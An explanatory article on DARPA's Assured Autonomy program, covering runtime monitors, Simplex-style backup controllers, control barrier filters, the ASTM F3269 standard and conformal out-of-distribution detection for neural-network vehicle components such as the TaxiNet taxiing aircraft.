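# DARPA's Assured Autonomy program and runtime monitors for learning-enabled military systems

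## What the DARPA program set out to do and the terms it used

Assured Autonomy was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the arm of the US Department of Defense that pays for early, risky technology. DARPA announced it in August 2017 and planned four years of work on keeping military vehicles safe when part of their software is a trained neural network. Universities, defence companies and research firms did the work on an aircraft, an Army ground vehicle and an underwater vehicle. Much of what they built was software that checks the network while the vehicle is moving and triggers a safe response, such as stopping, when a check fails.

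*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes an experimental system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Its 24-layer neural network, TaxiNet, takes in a picture of the taxiway and outputs the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance in metres from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A controller uses these values to steer the aircraft back towards the centreline, and the process repeats with a new picture.

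Suppose, for illustration, that the engineers trained such a network only on pictures taken in the morning, and the aircraft has to taxi in the afternoon, when the shadows fall the other way. The network still outputs two numbers for every picture, with no indication of how uncertain they are, and the controller acts on them whether they are right or wrong. If the aircraft is exactly on the line but the network places it a metre to the left, the controller steers right, off the line, and nothing in the loop detects the error.

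TaxiNet is what DARPA calls a learning-enabled component. *Assured Autonomy*, the official program page, defines this as a component whose behaviour comes from "background knowledge" that it acquires and updates through a learning process. DARPA deliberately made the definition broad enough to include classifiers trained on examples, control policies that software learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and algorithms that learn how a vehicle responds to its controls. The aircraft as a whole is a cyber-physical system, a machine in which software senses and controls physical processes.

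An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data engineers used to train the component. An afternoon picture is out-of-distribution for the network trained on morning pictures, but it would be ordinary for a network trained on pictures from all hours of the day. The network may still give a correct answer for an out-of-distribution input, but its training no longer gives a reason to expect one.

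A runtime monitor is software that checks a component or vehicle during operation and reports when a stated condition fails. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) compares it with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a design meets its specification. Both check a system against requirements written in advance, but most formal methods do this before the system runs, while a monitor does it during operation. On the taxiway, the condition might concern the input (whether the current image resembles the training images) or the vehicle (whether a second sensor also places it near the centreline). A monitor by itself only raises a warning. Engineers call it run-time assurance when the monitor can also override or replace the untrusted component, often by handing control to a simpler, verified backup controller.

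An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets its safety claims. For the taxiing aircraft, the top claim might be that it never leaves the paved surface. Narrower claims about the camera, the network, the controller and the brakes would support that claim, each based on test results, proofs or other engineering data.

### Continual assurance

Learning makes it harder to build an assurance case for a system. Sandeep Neema, the DARPA program manager, explained the difficulty to prospective bidders in August 2017 by comparing two braking systems (Neema, 2017, *Assured Autonomy*). The first was a manual brake-by-wire system, whose safety engineers can assure. The second was automated braking for collision avoidance, with a vision sensor, a trained neural network to interpret the images and a controller that learns the dynamics of the car. Neema argued that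 engineers could not assure the second system's safety because learning from data introduces uncertainty into the design and leads to unpredictable behaviour in operation.

One way around the problem is to run the vehicle until its accident record is convincing. Neema's briefing put the requirement for self-driving cars at 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion, citing a 2016 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In announcing the program, DARPA (2017) made the same objection to "equivalent levels of safety", under which an autonomous system has to match the accident rate of the human-operated system it replaces. Showing this by physical trials alone could take millions of trials over decades. Simulation reduces the number of trials, but in DARPA's view it gives very little confidence about rare, severe events, which matter most to a safety argument. Existing safety standards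 did not solve the problem either, because they were written mainly for systems with a human in the loop and on the assumption that a system stops learning once it is deployed.

DARPA's answer was continual assurance, in which engineers assure a system provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that assurance in operation as the system and its surroundings change. Neema's diagrams label the provisional part "conditional evidence" and give it a different symbol from ordinary evidence. In the taxiing example, suppose tests show that the network's position estimate is within half a metre of the truth on thousands of pictures like those in the training set. This result supports the claim that the aircraft will stay on the pavement, on condition that the pictures it meets in service are also like those in the training set. Nobody can settle that condition in advance, but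 a runtime monitor can check it for each picture. The test result counts as long as the check passes. When the check fails, the result no longer supports the claim, and the aircraft needs some other ground for safety, such as coming to a halt. Dynamic assurance means updating an assurance case, or an estimate of risk, in this way during operation.

The monitor therefore only has to check whether the condition behind the design-time evidence still holds, not whether the network is right. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal (2021), the public site for the program's software, explains that design-time analysis examines how the system behaves, while the runtime technologies detect anomalies and recover from them to keep the system within or close to the behaviour that the engineers analysed. This approach depends on accurate checks. A monitor that misses the change of light leaves the aircraft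 relying on evidence that no longer applies, and one that raises many false alarms, which are warnings given while the condition still holds, will stop the aircraft unnecessarily.

### Four technical areas and what passed between them

Neema split the work into four technical areas. One, design for assurance, covered the tools engineers use before a vehicle runs: modelling languages and formal verification for systems with learned parts, and simulators that drive a vehicle into behaviour its designers did not anticipate. Teams in this area gave their evidence and conditional evidence to the people assembling the assurance case, and were also a likely source of the conditions to monitor and the assumptions to check. One research goal was to generate monitors automatically from the design models.

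The monitors were part of assurance monitoring and control. Neema asked for monitors that enforce hard safety limits, monitors that enforce constraints on the system's architecture, and monitors that detect when operating data have drifted from training data. He also wanted learning algorithms that take safety into account as they learn. The working software went to the vehicles' owners, who installed it, and a stream of what Neema called "monitored evidence" went to the dynamic assurance teams.

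Teams in the dynamic assurance area had to turn all this into an argument. They were to express assurance cases formally enough for a computer to evaluate them during operation, include a measure of confidence, and then help install the result on the vehicle. Neema also had them guide the design and monitoring teams, which makes sense because the people building the argument are the first to see what evidence it lacks.

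The fourth area, integration and experimentation platforms, consisted of the vehicle owners. They supplied vehicle descriptions, simulators, and challenge problems, which are tasks on which other teams test their methods. The platforms and problems had to be unclassified so that universities could work on them. A company that won a platform award could not win one in any other area, even as a subcontractor, which kept the evaluators separate from the teams whose methods they evaluated.

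Neema gave bidders a hypothetical example, an autonomous ship that would first learn to obey the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea and later learn to trail another vessel. The example used only simulations in the first two phases and a physical stand-in for the ship in the third. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), an account of the first phase, doesn't mention a ship, however, and the program's teams had already tested their methods on a real aircraft and a real ground vehicle.

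### Schedule and targets

The plan had three phases, of 18, 15 and 15 months. Neema's chart shows them running from May 2018 to April 2022, with a demonstration in each and a "capstone" demonstration in the last. The first phase was for research and prototypes, the second for larger problems, and the third for maturing and integrating the tools.

Neema also proposed four measures of progress, with a value for each phase:

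- Monitoring overhead, the computing resources that the monitors use as a share of the system's normal use, would go from 50% in the first phase to 30% and then 10%.
- The assurance case would grow from 10 items of conditional evidence to 100 and then 1,000.
- Physical trials would fall to a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the existing requirement, which Neema put at 10,000 to 100,000 trials. By the end, 10 to 100 would have to suffice.
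- Design-time methods would handle systems with 20, 40 and then 100 dimensions (roughly, the number of quantities needed to describe the system's state), and with one or two learning-enabled components at first and four to six at the end.

Neema proposed these metrics as illustrations and told bidders to develop measures specific to their own approach. DARPA's account of the first phase describes what the vehicles did but gives no figures for any of the four metrics.

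The program's targets were ambitious. Overhead of 50% for ten items of conditional evidence averages 5% of normal computing use per item, while overhead of 10% for a thousand items averages 0.01%. If every item needed its own check, on a system of constant size, the computation per check would have to fall by a factor of 500 in under four years. Teams could meet the targets only with monitors that used very little computation or that each covered many conditions at once.

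### Teams, platforms and monitors

Neema had expected two platforms. Early in the program, the trade news service Inside Defense named Boeing and Northrop Grumman as their owners and reported that Boeing's testbeds included a modified Cessna. By the end of the first phase, a third evaluation team had joined from the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, and DARPA's account of that phase pairs most of the known research teams with one of the three evaluation teams.

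Collins Aerospace lists its academic partners and the technologies it planned, including the automatic synthesis of monitors. At SGT, a contractor based at a NASA research park in California, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty with each estimate, to quantify how much assurance a learned component deserves. A vehicle could use that number during operation to determine when to switch to another configuration. According to HRL Laboratories' *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy*, its ExACT project aimed to verify mathematically that a vehicle's algorithms lead to safe behaviour, taking the physics into account.

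Vanderbilt University's stated goal was close to DARPA's. Karsai's *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI* describes extending the design process into operation and making the traditional assurance argument "a dynamic, operational concept". Vardhan's *DARPA Program · 2019–2020* describes work at Vanderbilt on detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Sigdel's *Tools for Assured Autonomy* presents ReSonAte, a Vanderbilt framework that recalculates the probability of harmful outcomes as the state of the vehicle and its environment changes. Galois, a software research company, took part with what its *Assured Learning* calls a safety and verification framework.

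| Team | Platform partner and vehicle | Type of monitor or related product | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins Aerospace, with Stanford University, Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota | Boeing: taxiing aircraft and simulator | Run-time assurance architecture that intervenes when the learned component misbehaves | Collins Aerospace |
| University of California, Berkeley | Boeing: taxiing aircraft and simulator | "Eyes-closed" safety kernel, which detects an anomalous input and chooses a safe response (shared credit) | DARPA |
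| SGT | Boeing: taxiing aircraft and simulator | Statistical estimate of the assurance in a learned component | Asaadi and colleagues |
| HRL Laboratories | Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center: Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle | Monitor that measures how far the vehicle departs from a mathematical model | DARPA |
| Vanderbilt University | Northrop Grumman: autonomous underwater vehicle | Out-of-distribution detection; running estimate of risk | Vardhan; Sigdel |
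| University of Pennsylvania | Northrop Grumman: autonomous underwater vehicle | Joint work with Vanderbilt on monitoring operating conditions and replanning | DARPA |
| Galois | Several autonomous domains | Safety and verification framework | Galois |

It is unclear who developed the "eyes-closed" kernel. DARPA credits it to "the researchers" in a passage about Berkeley, Collins and SGT together, so the table lists it under Berkeley for convenience. The table also does not list everyone DARPA paid. Desai, Ghosh, Seshia and two co-authors, for instance, thank Assured Autonomy for part of the funding for *SOTER* (2018), a framework for building runtime assurance into robot software.

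DARPA wanted the program to produce publicly available tools that commercial and military engineers could add to their own design software. The catalogue on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal emphasizes design-time tools, with eight entries under formal verification and one under confidence estimation and monitoring. These headings somewhat understate the coverage of monitors, since two of the verification entries use ModelPlex, a method for verified runtime monitoring, and another part of the catalogue includes a language for generating monitor code that meets hard real-time deadlines.

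### Funding and end date

DARPA paid for the program out of its applied research budget. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), part of the agency's fiscal 2020 budget request, lists $15.7 million for Assured Autonomy in fiscal 2018, $17.52 million in fiscal 2019 and a request for $25.55 million in fiscal 2020. DARPA attributed the requested increase of nearly half to faster development and tests on several vehicles. The plans for 2020 included building monitors to detect when operating conditions drifted from training conditions. DARPA requested a similar amount that year, $26.05 million, for its better-known program on explainable AI. The three Assured Autonomy figures, which total $58.77 million, don't give the program's cost because the last is only a request and Neema's schedule put the whole third phase in later fiscal years.

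The program was scheduled to end in April 2022, but its actual end date is less certain. On 9 May 2022 the Pentagon's office for operational testing still had an entry for the program, DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), which listed William Martin as project lead. Most of the entry repeats DARPA's own program description, including the statement that the program "will prioritize" certain challenge problems, so it is weak evidence that any team was still working that month.

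## How a monitor and a backup controller bound an untrusted component

Aviation engineers usually show that software is safe by verifying the software itself. DO-178C, the standard for software on civil aircraft, requires them to demonstrate that a program meets its requirements and to provide confidence that it has no unintended functions. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) explained why his team at Collins Aerospace could not provide that confidence for a neural network such as TaxiNet.

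For ordinary code, engineers rely on traceability and structural coverage. Traceability links each requirement to the code that implements it and each line of code back to a requirement, so engineers can spot lines that have no requirement. Structural coverage measures how much of the program runs during tests based on the requirements. If some code never runs, usually the tests are incomplete or the code does something the requirements don't call for.

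Neither method reveals much about a trained network. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can name the requirement that a particular weight implements. Coverage is uninformative because the program applies the same arithmetic to every picture, so a single picture runs nearly all of the code whether the answer is right or wrong. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) adds that training can introduce unexpected behaviour that the usual activities can neither measure nor prevent. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a European report on neural networks in aviation, which attributes the problem to a "statistical rather than deterministic" link between requirements and implementation.

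Mathematical proof is difficult too. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath give three reasons in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*: networks can have millions of parameters, small changes in the surroundings can alter their output, and they have no formal specification. The last is perhaps the most difficult for TaxiNet, since a proof would need a mathematical description of every picture that shows the centreline a metre to the left.

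With run-time assurance, engineers verify only the simpler software around the network. That software has to keep the vehicle safe whatever the network does.

### The Simplex pattern

The most common arrangement is the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues on upgrading control systems while they run. Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001, describing it as "using simplicity to control complexity".

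A Simplex system repeats the following steps many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller, which may contain a neural network, computes a command from the sensor readings.
2. The backup controller computes its own command, such as full braking.
3. The monitor checks whether the untrusted command would take the vehicle across a safety boundary.
4. The switching logic sends the untrusted command to the vehicle if the check passes and the backup command if it fails.

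The monitor needs no information about how the untrusted controller works. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that verification therefore gets no harder as the untrusted controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. A team could retrain its network every week and keep the same safety argument, provided the monitor, switching logic and backup stayed the same.

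Designers also have to decide when the untrusted controller gets control back. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the check passes again, which can make the vehicle switch rapidly between the two controllers near the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators. A latched system keeps the backup in control until it meets a separate release condition, such as a fixed time or a human operator's approval. This prevents chatter but interrupts the mission for longer.

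### Safe states and recoverable states

The switching logic depends on where engineers draw the boundary. The safe set contains every state in which the vehicle is not currently violating a safety condition. For a vehicle driving towards a wall, it contains every combination of position and speed in which the vehicle has not hit the wall. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which is still in the safe set even though no controller can prevent the crash.

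Engineers therefore need a smaller set, containing only the states from which the backup can keep the vehicle safe. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, call this a recoverable set and define it by two conditions. It contains no unsafe state, and if the backup acts from any state in the set, the next state is in the set as well. (Terms vary in this field. Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the constraint set and the smaller one the safe set.)

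The monitor allows the untrusted command only if it leads to a state in the recoverable set, and otherwise switches to the backup. Miller and colleagues prove by induction that this rule is safe. Suppose the vehicle is in a recoverable state. If the untrusted command goes through, the next state is recoverable because the monitor has checked it. If the backup acts, the next state is recoverable by the definition of the set. A vehicle that starts in the set therefore never leaves it, and the set contains no unsafe states.

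A popular alternative is to simulate the untrusted controller a few seconds ahead and switch to the backup only if the system would leave the safe set. Miller and colleagues show with a three-state example that this can fail. The untrusted command leads from the starting state to a middle state that is not itself unsafe, so the monitor allows it. From the middle state, both controllers lead to the unsafe state. Simulating further ahead does not solve the problem, because one can always add more such states before the unsafe one. In their simulations of vehicles following a leader, they commonly found cases in which such monitors allowed safety violations.

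The recoverable-set rule can be too restrictive, though. In a second example from the same paper, the untrusted controller leaves the recoverable set for one step and then returns without intervention. Using this controller all the time would be safe, but the rule never allows it to act.

Finding the recoverable set is often the hardest part of the design. For simple vehicles, engineers can calculate it in advance and store it as a formula. For complex ones, the monitor can simulate the backup controller from the predicted next state and check that the path stays safe and ends in a maneuver or stop the vehicle can maintain indefinitely, such as standing still for a ground vehicle or circling in clear air for a fixed-wing aircraft. Simulation avoids calculating the whole set, but its predictions become more sensitive to noise as the path gets longer.

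### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 30 m away, and its backup controller brakes at 2 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 100/4 = 25 m. The vehicle is in a recoverable state because the backup controller can stop it 5 m short of the obstacle.

Now suppose that the monitor takes 0.5 s to detect a problem and apply the brakes. The vehicle covers 5 m in that time, which uses up the whole margin, and it stops just as it reaches the obstacle. With a delay of t seconds, the condition for a recoverable state at distance d and speed v becomes

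d ≥ vt + v²/4

and at 10 m/s the monitor must intervene no later than 30 m from the obstacle, although the brakes need only 25 m.

Even this assumes that the vehicle holds its speed during the delay. If the untrusted controller is accelerating at 1 m/s², the vehicle is moving at 10.5 m/s when the brakes come on and has a little under 25 m left. It needs 27.6 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 3.3 m/s. A sound monitor has to allow for the worst command the untrusted controller could give during the delay.

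It also needs a realistic model of the vehicle. If the pavement is wet and the brakes slow the vehicle at only 1.5 m/s², stopping takes 33 m even without a delay, and the monitor's formula counts some unrecoverable states as recoverable. Engineers can prevent this by calculating the set of recoverable states for the weakest braking they expect, but the monitor will then intervene earlier on dry pavement too.

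### Changing the command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the whole command, so the vehicle in the example goes straight from the network's control to full braking. A filter changes the command only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues call this method active set invariance filtering. At each moment, the software solves a small optimization problem:

choose u in U to minimize ‖u − u₀‖², subject to ∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

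Here x is the vehicle's state, u₀ is the untrusted controller's command, u is the command the vehicle receives, and U is the set of commands it can carry out. In the vehicle model, f describes how the state changes without a command, and g describes the effect of the command. The control barrier function h measures the remaining margin. It is positive inside the set in which the filter must keep the vehicle, and zero at the edge.

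The first term of the constraint is the rate at which the margin changes, so the margin may shrink no faster than α(h), where α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. The margin can therefore shrink quickly when the system is far from the edge, but the allowed rate falls to zero as the system reaches it.

In the braking example without a delay, the margin is h = d − v²/4. If u is the vehicle's acceleration and α(h) is simply h per second, the constraint becomes

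u ≤ 2h/v − 2

When the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s and is 40 m from the obstacle, the filter allows acceleration of up to 1 m/s². At the same speed but 35 m away, the vehicle may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 30 m the filter requires braking of at least 1 m/s², and at 25 m it requires the full 2 m/s². If the network already commands braking of 1.5 m/s² at 30 m, the filter leaves that command unchanged.

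Hobbs and colleagues simulated a similar stopping problem with both methods. The vehicle stayed within nearly the same region either way, but the filters were slightly more conservative because α makes them intervene earlier. Designers can adjust α to make the correction earlier and gentler or later and more abrupt.

The smoother behaviour requires more computation and a model in which the command enters in the simple form shown above. Engineers must also find a suitable h, which Miller and colleagues note can be difficult when the unsafe regions are not known in advance. A stricter version for uncertain conditions requires the constraint to hold for every disturbance within stated limits. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend a backup controller in case the optimization problem has no solution.

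### Four places to attach a monitor

The monitor described so far checks the vehicle's state. Cofer lists three other places to attach one, all closer to the network. The table shows all four options for a taxiing aircraft.

| Place | What the monitor checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Whether the picture comes from conditions in which the network performs poorly | An ordinary-looking picture that the network gets wrong |
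| Internal activations | Whether activity inside the network matches patterns linked to errors or low confidence | An error that occurs with a normal, confident pattern |
| Outputs | Whether the position estimates stay within limits and agree with one another | A plausible but wrong estimate, such as one metre left when the aircraft is on the line |
| System state | Whether the aircraft is close to the edge of the pavement | A fault in the sensors that measure its position, or a deviation too fast for the backup to correct |

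Monitors on the inputs can warn before the aircraft has moved off the line, but they can stop it for an unusual image that the network would have read correctly. A monitor on the system state checks the condition that matters for safety. It reacts only once the aircraft has begun to deviate, so engineers have to leave enough margin for the delay.

Output monitors are simple if a range check is enough. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues argue that it may not be, because it is hard to define a safe output without knowing the input. They also consider giving the monitor its own sensors, for example to detect poor visibility. Separate sensors protect the monitor from faults in the network's camera, but this approach works only if engineers already know which conditions degrade the network. They cite a counterargument from Jha and colleagues,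 who recommend giving the monitor the same sensor data as the main system because they expect the main system to have better perception.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

ASTM International, a standards organization, published the first standard for this kind of design in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The 2021 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269), was developed for unmanned aircraft but may also apply to parts of crewed ones. The standard's term for the untrusted component is "complex function", which covers any hardware or software that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance. Examples include a neural network and a commercial car part whose source code is unavailable.

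The standard requires four trusted components around the complex function. Three correspond to the Simplex monitor, switch and backup. The fourth, the input manager, checks data before the monitor or backup uses it, for instance by rejecting a compass reading outside 0 to 360 degrees.

Designers must define both the limits that the system may never cross and an earlier threshold at which the monitor activates the backup. In the braking example, the limit is the obstacle, and the threshold at 10 m/s is the 30 m point. If the vehicle passes the limit, the run-time assurance system has failed. The standard requires designers to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery, because those delays determine how far apart the threshold and the limit must be.

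They also have to calculate the system's coverage, which is the set of operating conditions in which at least one monitor and at least one backup are known to work:

coverage = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ …)

Each M is the set of conditions in which one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and each B is the set in which one backup can keep the vehicle safe. Suppose a taxiing aircraft has a monitor that needs a satellite signal and a backup that engineers have verified only on dry pavement. Together they cover only dry pavement where a satellite signal is available, and the standard forbids using the system anywhere else. Designers can add monitors and backups to fill the gaps or accept a smaller operational design domain.

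F3269 leaves most of the numbers to the designer. For example, it recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate, but the value depends on the specification of the aircraft or other system. A safety assessment determines the level of rigour for the trusted components. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, these components need the same level of assurance that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed. The standard also advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

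### Whether the monitor is easier to verify than the network

The main objection to this approach is that the monitor and backup may be as hard to verify as the network. Cofer listed this as a potential problem in his own presentation of the Collins Aerospace design.

Fenn and colleagues, of BAE Systems, the University of York and NASA's Ames Research Center, argue that many monitors for out-of-distribution inputs are themselves built with machine learning, so verifying them raises the same difficulties. They also argue that a monitor for the operational design domain needs a complete description of that domain, which is hard to write for a camera. Specifying a monitor for pictures that resemble the training data but fool the network is even harder, because nobody knows in advance what those pictures look like.

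Fenn and colleagues also question how much run-time assurance can reduce the verification the network needs. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, for the most critical functions, to level E. They argue that if the monitor and backup have to meet level A, current practice still requires the network to meet at least level C and the monitor to detect every network failure in all operating conditions. They doubt that either requirement is feasible. F3269, by contrast, presents run-time assurance as an alternative for functions whose developers cannot produce the usual evidence. If Fenn and colleagues are right, the architecture reduces the DO-178C problem for the most critical functions but doesn't remove it.

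One reply is that the monitor's task is much simpler than the network's. The network may have to steer smoothly in changing light, while the monitor in the braking example only evaluates a one-line inequality. Engineers can verify that inequality with ordinary methods, and it stays the same even if the network grows. Fenn and colleagues agree that the prospects are better when engineers can specify the decision logic precisely.

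The backup controller may not need full verification either. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design in which even a neural network can propose the recovery path. The monitor simulates each proposed path and accepts it only if it stays safe and ends in a state where the vehicle can remain. If a new proposal fails, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. Engineers then need to verify the checking software and the vehicle model, but not the software that proposes the paths.

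The Air Force has fielded a run-time assurance system, Auto GCAS, that takes control from an F-16 pilot to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

These replies are convincing when the monitor has a reliable measurement of the vehicle's state. A verified inequality still gives the wrong answer if the distance it receives is wrong. For an aircraft on a taxiway, satellite navigation can provide the position without a learned component, so the monitor can be much simpler than TaxiNet. If only the camera can detect a vehicle crossing the taxiway, the monitor has to find that vehicle in the image, and the objection applies in full.

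The backup has a similar limitation, because the more it has to do, the closer it comes to the complexity of the controller it replaces. Braking is simple to verify and usually safe on a taxiway, but stopping on an active runway is itself hazardous. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its backup has to keep it flying and avoid terrain and other traffic. Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance if a simple controller can meet the design requirements, since engineers could then use that controller alone.

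## Monitors that check whether an input resembles the training data

With DARPA funding, a team at Vanderbilt University built a monitor that checks whether each picture reaching a network such as TaxiNet resembles the training pictures. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes two versions, both of which use inductive conformal anomaly detection, a statistical method that ranks each new picture against a stored set of ordinary ones. The method lets engineers set the false alarm rate in advance, but the guarantee on that rate depends on an assumption that video does not satisfy.

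### From a picture to a p-value

Engineers first divide their ordinary pictures into two sets. They use the larger one, the proper training set, to train a second neural network that measures how unusual a picture is. This network never trains on the smaller one, the calibration set, so its scores for those pictures show the scores to expect for new pictures taken in ordinary conditions.

The second network gives every picture a nonconformity score, which is higher for more unusual pictures. Engineers compute the calibration scores in advance and store them in a sorted list. During operation, the monitor computes the score α of each new picture and converts it to a p-value, the share of calibration pictures that are at least as unusual:

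p = (number of calibration scores ≥ α) / (number of calibration pictures)

If 20 out of 2,000 calibration pictures score at least as high as the new one, p is 0.01. An ordinary picture is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so only about one in a hundred has a p-value that low. This is true whatever the score measures, so even a random number would give the promised rate of false alarms, though it would be useless for finding unusual pictures. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and the share of unusual pictures the monitor catches depends on how good the score is.

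The formula gives p = 0 to a picture that scores higher than every calibration picture. The monitor later raises p to a negative power, which is undefined when p is zero. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) uses a common correction that adds 1 to the numerator and denominator. With 2,040 calibration pictures, the smallest possible p-value is then 1/2,041.

Vanderbilt's two versions use different scores. The first comes from a variational autoencoder, a network with two halves. The encoder compresses a picture into a probability distribution over a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from a random sample of that distribution. Because it has practised only on ordinary pictures, the autoencoder should rebuild them well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the squared reconstruction error:

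α = ‖z − z′‖²

The formula adds up the squared differences between the original picture, z, and its reconstruction, z′. The monitor draws several samples for each picture, for example ten, and each sample produces its own reconstruction, score and p-value.

The second version uses deep support vector data description, or deep SVDD. Its network φ turns each picture into a point, and training pulls the points for ordinary pictures towards a fixed centre c. The score is the squared distance from that centre:

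α = ‖φ(z) − c‖²

Before this training begins, engineers set c to the average of the network's outputs for the training pictures. They also leave out the constant terms that most networks contain, because with them the network could learn to map every picture to c. Deep SVDD gives only one score per picture, so this version of the monitor combines the p-values of the last few pictures.

### From p-values to an alarm

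A monitor that raised an alarm at every p-value below 0.01 would be unusable on a moving vehicle. At 20 pictures a second, it would raise a false alarm about every five seconds. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combine N p-values into one number, the simple mixture martingale:

M = ∫₀¹ [ε p₁^(ε−1)] × [ε p₂^(ε−1)] × … × [ε p_N^(ε−1)] dε

Each p-value contributes a factor ε p^(ε−1), where ε lies between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.5, the factor is 5 for a p-value of 0.01 and about 0.7 for a p-value of 0.5. Small p-values therefore increase the product, and moderate or large ones reduce it. For ordinary pictures the factor averages exactly 1, like the return on a fair bet, which is why mathematicians call M a martingale. The integral averages over every value of ε, so engineers don't have to pick one.

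M can become very large, so the monitor uses its logarithm. Ten p-values of 0.01 give a natural logarithm of about 19, while ten of 0.5 give about −1.6. Nine p-values of 0.5 and one of 0.01 give about −0.9, so a single outlier has little effect.

The SVDD monitor raises an alarm when log M exceeds a threshold. One setting in the 2020 paper uses a window of ten pictures and a threshold of 14. If eight of the pictures have p-values of 0.01 and the other two have p-values of 0.5, log M is about 13.3 and the monitor does not raise an alarm. If a ninth picture also has a p-value of 0.01, log M rises to about 16.1, which triggers the alarm.

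The autoencoder monitor gets a value of M from every single picture, so it needs another way to ignore brief disturbances. It keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ₋₁ − δ)

The monitor subtracts δ at every step so that the total stays near zero in ordinary conditions, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold τ. In one of the paper's settings, δ is 6 and τ is 156. If log M stays at 19, the total grows by 13 with each picture and reaches the threshold after 12 pictures, or 0.6 seconds. If only one picture is unusual, two ordinary pictures with a log M of −1.6 bring the total back to zero.

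### The emergency-braking test

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both versions in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped vehicle about 100 m ahead. A perception network estimates the distance from the camera picture, and a controller that learned by trial and error sets the braking force, aiming to stop the car 1 to 3 m short of the other vehicle. The 8,160 training pictures contained rain at levels from 0 to 20 on CARLA's scale of 0 to 100. Another 2,040 pictures made up the calibration set. On test pictures with rain in the same range as the training pictures, the distance estimate was off by an average of 0.56 m.

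In each of 200 test episodes, the rain began at a level between 0 and 10 and grew at a random rate. It stayed within the training range in 108 episodes and exceeded it in the other 92. CARLA's rain changes only the picture and does not make the road slippery. Even so, in one episode the rain passed level 20 after two seconds, the error in the distance estimate grew to almost 11 m, and the car hit the vehicle in front.

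The table shows eight of the paper's twelve settings. The delay starts when the rain passes level 20, and one frame lasts 0.05 seconds.

| Monitor | Samples or window length | Alarm threshold | False alarms in 108 normal episodes | Misses in 92 heavy-rain episodes | Average delay (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 42 | 2 | 0 | 17.9 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 19.8 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 156 | 0 | 0 | 18.7 |
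| Autoencoder | 20 | 250 | 2 | 0 | 17.6 |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 14.4 |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 17.8 |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 |

No setting missed a heavy-rain episode or gave more than two false alarms. Deep SVDD was usually faster, and with a window of 20 images it raised the alarm in about two thirds of a second, with no false alarms.

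The choice of thresholds may make these results look better than they are. Cai and Koutsoukos used "a simple search" to find thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 frames, and they describe no separate episodes for that search. If they searched on the 200 test episodes, they chose thresholds that happened to suit those episodes. Small changes in threshold can affect the counts, since raising the SVDD threshold from 16 to 17 removes the only false alarm.

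The sample is also small. Even on fresh episodes, zero false alarms in 108 episodes would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. The normal episode that the paper illustrates lasts seven seconds, and 108 episodes of that length add up to less than 13 minutes of driving.

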